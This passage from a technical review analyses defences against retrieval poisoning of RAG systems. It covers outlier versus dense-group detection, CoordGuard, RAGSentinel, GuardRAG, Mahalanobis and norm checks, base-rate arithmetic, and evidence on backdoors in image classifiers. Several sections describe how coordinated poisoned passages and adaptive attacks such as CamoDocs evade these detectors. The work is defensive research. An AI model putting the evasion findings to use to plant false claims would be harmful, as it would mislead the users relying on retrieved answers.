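| PoisonedRAG, white-box, MS MARCO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| PoisonCraft, MS MARCO | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

In the two middle rows, poisoned documents are closer to clean documents than clean documents are to one another. A check that measures average distance to the clean documents would rank the poison as more normal than the clean text. A clean reference set stops poisoned documents from making one another look normal, but it doesn't solve this problem.

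If the defender measures distance from the centre of the retrieved batch, the group causes a further error. For $n$ documents with distances $d_{ij}$ between them, the squared distance of document $i$ from the centre is

$$\frac1n\sum_j d_{ij}^2-\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{j,l}d_{jl}^2 .$$

The second term is the same for every document, so the ranking depends on each document's average squared distance to the rest of the batch. Documents in a tight group are very close to several others, which lowers this average. The next table applies the formula to ten retrieved documents, using the black-box PoisonedRAG distances and assigning each pair the average distance for its type.

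| Poisoned documents among ten | HotpotQA: poisoned | HotpotQA: clean | MS MARCO: poisoned | MS MARCO: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

This check can fail even when poisoned documents are a minority. On HotpotQA, a single poisoned document is further from the centre than a typical clean one, as the outlier assumption requires. With three poisoned documents the difference disappears, and with five the check would flag clean documents first. On MS MARCO, even a single poisoned document is closer to the centre than a typical clean one.

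### Looking for the dense group

Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, call coordinated poison a "dense inlier". Its passages must be relevant enough for the system to retrieve them and similar enough in meaning to support the same claim, so a filter that removes isolated passages tends to miss them. In the main test, the attacker added three passages per question directly to the pool of candidates that the retriever ranked, and the system retrieved five. At least one poisoned passage reached the top five for 94% of questions, and all three did for 53%. When the attacker had to plant the passages in the collection instead, these figures fell to 77% and 20%.

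Their defence, CoordGuard, searches for the group instead. It gives every pair of retrieved passages the weight

$$W_{ij}=S_{ij}\min(s_i,s_j),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the two passages and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their similarities to the question. A pair gets a high weight only if the passages resemble each other and both are relevant. CoordGuard links the pairs whose weights are unusually high for that question. It then scores each linked group by its members' similarity to one another, their relevance and their number, and removes the group with the highest score.

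CoordGuard removed all the poison in 73% of attacks, compared with 17% for a filter that removes isolated passages. Deleting passages at random, in the same numbers as CoordGuard, removed all the poison in 21% of attacks, so looking for isolated passages seems to have been no better than guessing.

Finding the tightest group is easier than deciding whether it is malicious. Across seven embedding models, CoordGuard's score had an AUC of 0.657 to 0.740. AUC is the chance that a poisoned set of retrieved passages scores higher than a clean set, so the clean set scored higher in at least a quarter of such pairs. Honest sources that describe the same event also resemble one another and the question.

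The defender therefore has to choose between missing attacks and deleting good evidence. The table compares two ways of using CoordGuard on Natural Questions. The stricter rule calculates the p-values that Bates and colleagues describe from 500 clean questions, and removes a group only if $p\le0.10$.

| Rule | Attack success (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.6 | 32.8 |
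| Always remove the top group | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Remove it only if $p\le0.10$ | 32.5 | 30.8 |

Always removing the top group affects about 90% of clean questions and loses two fifths of the correct answers. The stricter rule affects only 10% of clean questions, but it intervenes in 51% of attacks. The loss of accuracy also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, always removing the group reduced accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. On Natural Questions, most of the questions that lost a correct answer had only one source of evidence, and CoordGuard had deleted it.

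GuardRAG has the same difficulty when clean documents repeat one another. Its accuracy was 90% on ordinary clean documents but 72% after the experimenters added paraphrases of correct passages, and it deleted nearly 36% of the clean documents in that test. Exact copies did not cause this problem, because GuardRAG removes near-duplicates before looking for groups.

### When poison is an outlier after all

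Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, still treat poison as an outlier and report good results, but they don't look for it in the retriever's embeddings. They use a second model, whose internal state is a vector $h_0$ when it reads the question alone and $h_i$ when it reads the question with document $i$. The difference between them,

$$\delta_i=h_i-h_0 ,$$

is the shift that the document causes. After ignoring coordinates that hardly respond and capping unusually long shifts, RAGSentinel subtracts the average shift of all the retrieved documents. This removes much of what the documents share because they are on the same subject. What remains should depend more on how their claims differ.

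RAGSentinel then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the remaining vectors. A minority of outliers can't move this point as easily as they can move the mean. RAGSentinel scores each document by how much its direction differs from those of the median and the document's nearest neighbours. The language model receives at most half of the retrieved documents, chosen from those with the lowest scores.

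In the main tests, one of the ten retrieved documents was poisoned. RAGSentinel kept attack success at or below 11% across three language models, three datasets and three attacks. On Natural Questions with the Mistral-7B language model, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 40% to 4%. Without an attack, RAGSentinel's effect on accuracy ranged from no loss on MS MARCO with Mistral-7B to a fall from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1.

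The method worked less well as the number of poisoned documents rose. When two of the ten documents were poisoned, attack success stayed below 14%. When four or more were poisoned, the language model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. The method can therefore fail even when most of the documents are clean.

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes all the poison if clean documents are a majority and the two groups are far enough apart, but the separation they require is extreme. One condition is that the mean of the clean vectors, after subtraction of the overall average, is longer than

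$$\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta ,$$

where $k$ is the number of retrieved documents, $k'$ the number of poisoned ones and $\Delta$ the largest distance between any two clean vectors. The vectors sum to zero after the subtraction, so with one poisoned document in ten the clean mean is only a ninth as long as the poisoned vector. Meeting the condition then requires the poisoned vector to lie more than 12.5 times as far from the clean mean as the two most distant clean vectors lie from each other. Real documents are unlikely to separate so cleanly, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem.

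Poisoned documents therefore appear as outliers only if they are a small minority of the documents under inspection and the defender measures them in a space where a false claim separates documents more than the ordinary differences between clean ones do. A lone poisoned document on MS MARCO met the first condition in GuardRAG's embeddings but not the second. RAGSentinel tries to meet the second by removing the shared subject.

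Poisoned documents form a dense group when the retriever returns at least two or three of them and they agree with one another more than the clean ones do. Li and colleagues tested this by varying only how many of the language model's five passages were poisoned.

| Poisoned passages | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, CoordGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 21 |
| 2 | 54 | 7 |
| 3 | 58 | 8 |

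CoordGuard was least effective against a single poisoned passage, which has no other poisoned passage to form a group with. It still helped, which suggests that the lone passage often formed a group with relevant clean ones and CoordGuard deleted them together. GuardRAG, which removes only groups of three or more, also becomes unreliable when the system retrieves few poisoned documents.

A defender doesn't know in advance how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned. Neither approach measures truth, so RAGSentinel could treat one corrected document among nine outdated ones as an outlier, and CoordGuard could treat several accurate accounts of the same event as coordinated.

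### Attackers who know what the detector looks for

RAGSentinel depends on false claims leaving a detectable trace in a model's internal vectors. Defences for backdoored image classifiers, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, made a similar assumption, and attackers learned to violate it. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the assumption that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate clusters inside the trained network.

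Qi and colleagues confirmed that this happens with many known attacks and suggested two reasons. The network may learn to respond so strongly to the attacker's mark that the rest of the image has little effect. It may also learn the poisoned images as a separate task, with the mark as a shortcut to the answer. They then designed attacks that weaken both effects. The vectors of the poisoned images kept more of their ordinary content and scattered more widely, so defences that look for a separate cluster failed, even though the backdoor still worked. The attacker needed to change only a small part of the training data and had no control over training.

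Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on the altered data tended to label other images "cat" when they added a hat, even though the training set contained no false labels and a hat is an ordinary object. Some backdoors arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an image can make a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet data label the whole image "tennis ball".

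Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Retrieval has the same problem, since natural hubs have query counts similar to those of malicious ones. Khaddaj and colleagues recommend an assumption tied to the attack's success, and they assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the model's predictions most. If an attacker uses a weaker feature, some natural feature would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

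Similarity to the question is the property most closely tied to a poisoned document's success in retrieval, but relevant clean documents share it. An attack can succeed without its documents being isolated or tightly grouped, so an attacker may be able to avoid both.

Tests on GuardRAG suggest that avoiding a tight group is possible but involves a trade-off for the attacker. When an attacker could use feedback from the defence, GuardRAG removed only 72% of the poisoned documents, and the attack succeeded for 23% of questions, compared with 77% without the defence. GuardRAG removed 99% of the poisoned documents when the attacker merely divided five documents into groups of three and two with different content. It deletes only one group per question, so it could have removed at most 60% if the two groups had stayed apart in the embedding space. The embeddings evidently remained close together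 despite the different wording.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack that spreads its documents out in the embedding space. The attack had a high average success rate across seven defences, three language models and three benchmarks. TrustRAG, a defence that clusters the retrieved documents, could reduce that rate, but only by making the system substantially less useful for questions that depend on retrieval.

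CoordGuard performed fairly well in more limited tests. Less coordinated passages succeeded 29% of the time with CoordGuard and 55% of the time without a defence. When the attacker chose passages that lowered CoordGuard's score, success rose only from 18% to 22%. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the passages against the whole defended system.

Quan and colleagues didn't test RAGSentinel against a similar attacker, one who can consult its second model. They tried three attacks by people who know every step of the method but can't consult that model, and the success rate on HotpotQA rose from about 8% to at most 11%. They argue that attackers can't easily control how a document shifts the model's internal state. But the default model, BGE-M3, is publicly available, so an attacker who guessed the defender's choice could measure the shifts directly. Quan and colleagues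 acknowledge that defending against an attacker with access to the second model remains an open problem.

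## When is a density-aware measure the better choice?

A density-aware measure is the better choice if poisoned documents differ from clean ones in directions along which clean documents vary little, and if the defender has enough clean data to learn those directions. We can write the first requirement as an inequality, and the second leads to conditions the defender can test.

### The inequality

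Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of clean embeddings along the $i$-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix. Suppose a poisoned document lies a displacement $\delta$ away from where a clean one would, and let $w_i$ be the share of $\|\delta\|^2$ along that eigenvector, so that the shares add up to 1. By the earlier noise formulas, the displacement raises the two squared scores by these numbers of standard deviations:

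$$\text{L2: }\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad \text{Mahalanobis: }\frac{\|\delta\|^2\sum_i w_i/\lambda_i}{\sqrt{2d}} .$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio

$$R=\lambda_{\text{rms}}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\lambda_i},\qquad \lambda_{\text{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives the stronger signal if $R>1$. The length of the displacement cancels out of $R$, so only its direction matters. For a displacement along a single eigenvector, $R=\lambda_{\text{rms}}/\lambda_i$, so the Mahalanobis distance gives the stronger signal if the variance along that eigenvector is below the root mean square of all the variances.

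If the direction is random, each $w_i$ averages $1/d$, and $R$ averages

$$\lambda_{\text{rms}}\cdot\frac1d\sum_i\frac1{\lambda_i}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{rms}}}{\lambda_{\text{harm}}},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{harm}}$ is the harmonic mean of the variances. A root mean square is never smaller than a harmonic mean, and the two are equal only if all the variances are equal. A random displacement therefore never favours the L2 distance on average, and the scores tie only for isotropic data. A displacement along the widest direction does favour L2 if the data are anisotropic, because the largest variance then exceeds the root mean square.

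The table applies this to the hypothetical 768-dimensional space with 8 directions of variance 100 and 760 of variance 1, where $\lambda_{\text{rms}}$ is 10.25.

| Displacement | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Along a narrow direction | 10.25 |
| In a random direction, on average | 10.1 |
| Spread over the directions in proportion to their variances | 5.0 |
| Along a wide direction | 0.10 |

The Mahalanobis distance gives a stronger signal than L2 even when the displacement resembles the ordinary variation of clean documents, as in the third row. In general, $R$ for such a displacement is $\sqrt{d/PR}$, where $PR$ is the participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions. Parupudi's figures give an $R$ of 1.6 for all-MiniLM-L6, 2.9 for E5-large and 11 for E5-Mistral. In the hypothetical space, L2 gives the stronger signal only if more than 91% of the squared displacement lies along the eight wide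 directions.

The L2 check can do much better when the displacement is along a wide direction. A displacement of 40 along one such direction is four standard deviations. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the L2 check detects about 83% of documents displaced this way. The Mahalanobis check detects about 11%, because of the noise from the other 767 directions. A defender concerned about both kinds of displacement can run both checks, each with its threshold at the 97.5th percentile, which keeps the combined false-positive rate at 5% or less. The higher threshold moderately lowers the Mahalanobis check's detection rate, from 78% to about 69% for a displacement of 10 along a narrow direction.

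All of this assumes normally distributed clean data, a known covariance matrix and a displacement that is not too large. With a very large displacement, most of the noise comes from variation among the poisoned documents, and L2 loses its advantage even along wide directions. *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T² Test for High-Dimensional Means* (2017) proves a similar result for tests of a group's mean. If the covariance is known and the signal is strong, the Mahalanobis test has the most power in a family that includes the Euclidean test.

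### The cost of estimating the covariance

A real defender has to estimate the covariance matrix, which weakens the Mahalanobis check. Hu and Bai (2016), in *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance*, give power formulas for a Mahalanobis test and a Euclidean test of whether the mean of $n$ observations equals a given value. Their Euclidean formula has $\sqrt n$ where it should have $n$. With that corrected, the ratio of the two signals is

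$$R\,\sqrt{1-\frac dn}.$$

The same factor applies to a single new document if the defender fits the matrix to $n$ normally distributed reference documents, without shrinkage, and sets the threshold on held-back documents. In 768 dimensions, the check keeps 48% of its signal with 1,000 reference documents, 78% with 2,000 and 95% with 8,000. The earlier figure of 16,000 was the number needed to limit the inflation of new documents' distances to 5%. A threshold set on held-back documents already accounts for that inflation, so fewer reference documents are enough.

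For a displacement spread in proportion to the variances, the two checks break even at

$$n=\frac{d^2}{d-PR},$$

or about 610 reference documents for all-MiniLM-L6 and 1,160 for E5-large. These numbers are only slightly larger than the models' 384 and 1,024 coordinates. On strongly anisotropic embeddings, even a poor estimate of the covariance may be better than none.

Hu and Bai emphasise the opposite case, in which the Euclidean test performs better because the Mahalanobis test requires estimating too many quantities. The formula supports this when $n$ is close to $d$ or the data are nearly isotropic. But their power formula for the Euclidean test assumes that no single direction dominates the variance, which may not hold for strongly anisotropic embeddings.

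### Comparisons on the same embeddings

The closest published comparisons concern toxic prompts, unfamiliar code and unusual texts, not poisoned documents. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), Euclidean distance from the mean separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

The same paper's larger tests are much less favourable. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.77 to 0.84. To catch 95% of the toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance would have had to flag 96% to 98% of the safe ones, and nearest-neighbour distance 81% to 94%. On four of six collections of harmful requests, both AUROCs were below 0.5, which means the harmful requests tended to be scored as more typical than the safe ones.

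The gap may exist because the larger tests drew their safe texts from four different sources, or because the first comparison overfitted. If it fitted the covariance matrix to the same 10,000 safe texts it scored, normally distributed data in 1,024 dimensions would give an AUROC of about 0.96 even if toxic and safe texts had identical distributions. The 0.944 is convincing only if the safe texts it scored were held out of the fit.

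Ganguly and colleagues propose a method that counts which reference texts and new texts fall within one another's neighbourhoods. At a 95% detection rate, it flagged less than 2% of safe texts, while a version that compared each new text only with the reference set flagged 21% to 35%. The full method's additional counts depend on which other new texts are being tested. These tests included many harmful texts, so the result may not carry over to a collection with five poisoned documents.

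*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) tested whether embedding distances could distinguish unfamiliar program code from code like that in a training set. The table gives each score's best result over many settings.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours, after whitening | 0.739 |
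| Distance to nearest neighbours, unchanged embeddings | 0.710 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.547 |

They conclude that code forms many separate clusters, which one normal distribution can't describe. The Mahalanobis result is weak evidence for this, because their version rescaled each coordinate separately and ignored how coordinates vary together. The drop in the best AUROC from 0.739 with one neighbour to 0.598 with 100 is better evidence, because we would expect it if familiar code lies in many small groups. Whitening, which uses the full covariance matrix, improved the neighbour score slightly, so a defender can combine the two approaches by measuring neighbour distances on whitened embeddings.

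The choice of score may matter less than what the embedding model represents. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested ten detection methods, including nearest-neighbour distance but not Mahalanobis distance, on 33 embeddings of each dataset. When the unusual texts were encyclopaedia entries from other categories, the average AUROC of the ten methods reached 98% with the best embedding. When they were negative film reviews among positive ones, the average with the best embedding was only 56% on one dataset and 72% on another. Texts that disagree about the same subject therefore seem harder to separate than texts about different subjects. A false answer to a question usually has the same subject as the true ones.

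### Conditions and tests

**Enough reference documents.** The defender should fit the score on one part of the clean data, set the threshold on a second part and measure false positives on a third, then repeat this with half as many documents in the first part. If the score then detects noticeably fewer known poisoned examples at the same false-positive rate, the reference set is too small. Xian and colleagues chose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation. If the defender does the same but tries values up to and including $\beta=1$, the experiment also shows whether the L2 distance would do better.

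**A density-aware measure is the better choice when its reference set is free of poison.** Even a few per cent of poison can inflate the variance along its own direction, which makes the poison harder to detect. The L2 distance is less exposed, because poison can shift the mean but there is no covariance matrix to distort. No test can prove that a reference set is clean, but the defender can refit the score several times, leaving out one source of documents each time. If some documents look ordinary only when a particular source is in the reference set, a person should inspect that source.

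If one cluster is fitted to all the data, the false-positive rate should be about 5% within each subject, not just overall. If a few subjects produce most of the false alarms, the defender can subtract a separate mean for each subject or use neighbour distances. Even if the rates are equal, there may be empty gaps between subjects where a single ellipsoid would accept a poisoned document. Such gaps may be the reason if neighbour distance catches test documents that the Mahalanobis distance misses. Fitting a separate covariance matrix to every neighbourhood probably won't help. When Ganguly and colleagues replaced the spheres in their method with ellipsoids fitted to each point's neighbours, the ellipsoids became extremely elongated and detection fell almost to chance.

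A density-aware measure is better suited to a stable collection, because clean documents can become outliers just by being new. In the experiments on program code, examples from the latest year were on average 0.71 from their nearest neighbour in the training set, compared with about 0.49 for familiar code. To check that the collection is stable, the defender can score 1,000 new documents from trusted sources every month. If it is, about 50 should exceed a threshold at the 95th percentile. If the defender set that threshold using 1,000 held-back documents, chance could plausibly raise the count to 70, but a higher count suggests that the collection has changed. Li and colleagues, who developed CoordGuard, advise recalibrating their own detector after any change to the retriever, the collection or the number of documents retrieved.

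A density-aware measure is the better choice when **the poison does not form a dense group**. To test whether such a group would fool the measure, the defender can add harmless stand-ins to a copy of the collection, such as several paraphrases of the same invented fact, and retrieve them with a matching question. If their scores fall as more are added, the check is using the stand-ins as evidence of what is normal. Measuring against a fixed clean reference set avoids that error, but a group that lies among clean documents will still pass. The defender then needs a test for groups, such as GuardRAG or CoordGuard.

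A density-aware score is reliable when these conditions hold, but $R$ still depends on where the poison lies. A defender with examples of the attacks they fear can estimate the shares $w_i$. For each example, they subtract the average embedding of clean documents on the same question from the example's embedding, then measure the difference along each eigenvector.

### When a norm check is enough

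A norm check is enough if the retriever ranks by inner product, clean embeddings have similar lengths, and the main threat is a passage that has to match many different queries. The attacker then needs a long vector, and measuring length is the most direct way to find it.

A defender can test whether an attack needs an unusually long vector by sampling real queries and calculating how long a vector along their mean would have to be to enter the top ten results for, say, a tenth of them. If that length is well above the 99.9th percentile of clean lengths, a norm check covers this threat. If it is within the normal range, the attacker can use a vector of ordinary length.

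The main advantage of a norm check over a Mahalanobis score is that it needs less data and maintenance. To use a Mahalanobis score, the defender has to collect thousands of clean documents to fit its covariance matrix, then refit it as the collection changes. A norm check needs only enough clean documents to set one threshold. The difference in computation matters less, because a Mahalanobis score takes about 590,000 multiplications per document in 768 dimensions, and an ordinary computer can score a million documents in minutes at most.

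The norm check takes little compute, but Zhang and colleagues' benchmark showed that it is nearly useless if the retriever uses cosine similarity. It is also insufficient against attacks on single questions, because they seldom need long vectors.

### Five poisoned documents in a million

Suppose a collection holds a million documents, five of them poisoned, and the defender sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores. The check flags about 50,000 clean documents, so even if it catches all five poisoned ones, only about 1 in 10,000 flagged documents is poisoned.

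A better score can't change this while the threshold stays the same, because it can only catch more of the five. But it may still catch some of them at a much stricter threshold. The last column of the table shows how the Mahalanobis check performs in the hypothetical space on documents displaced by 10 along a narrow direction.

| Threshold (percentile) | Clean documents flagged | Correct flags, if the check catches all five | Share that the Mahalanobis check catches |
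|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 78% |
| 99.9th | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 27% |
| 99.9995th | 5 | 1 in 2 | 3% |

At the strictest threshold, the check would catch 95% of the poison only if the displacement were about 16 standard deviations. Setting that threshold would take about 200,000 held-out clean documents.

The alternative is to screen only the documents retrieved for each question. *TriShieldRAG* allows its embedding check to run at either point, and notes that the computation needed to check retrieved documents doesn't depend on the size of the collection. More of the flags are also correct, because poisoned documents make up a larger share of the retrieved documents than of the collection. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day from five documents each, and an attacker has poisoned all five documents for one of those questions. At the 95th percentile, the check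 flags about 2,500 clean documents a day, so at best 1 flag in 500 is correct, or 1 in 6 if 100 of the questions are under attack. The share of correct flags depends on how many questions are under attack, not on how much of the collection is poisoned.

The same arithmetic applies to tests for groups. At the stricter setting described earlier, CoordGuard intervened on 51% of attacked questions and about 10% of clean ones. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, about 1 in 200 interventions will be on an attacked question.

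False alarms also have different consequences at the two points. A document flagged on entry can wait for a reviewer, but a system answering a question has to decide at once. With five documents per question and independent errors, a 5% false-positive rate would remove at least one clean document from 23% of clean questions. Time is a smaller obstacle, since CoordGuard typically added 33 milliseconds per question, less than a tenth of the time the language model took to answer.

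The few documents retrieved for a question are a poor basis for deciding what is normal, because poisoned documents may outnumber clean ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, a filter that removed the retrieved passages least relevant to the question eliminated all the poisoned ones in only 8% of attacks. Retrieved documents should therefore be scored against the same fixed reference set as new documents.

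Removing poisoned passages is not always enough to get a correct answer. On questions where the attack had succeeded, CoordGuard led to a correct answer 21% of the time. Replacing the deleted passages with the next most relevant ones raised this to 40%. Those replacements could not include the poisoned passages, because the experimenters had added them after the first stage of the search. When they forced the deleted passages into the pool of replacements, the poison returned, so a real system would have to screen the replacements too.
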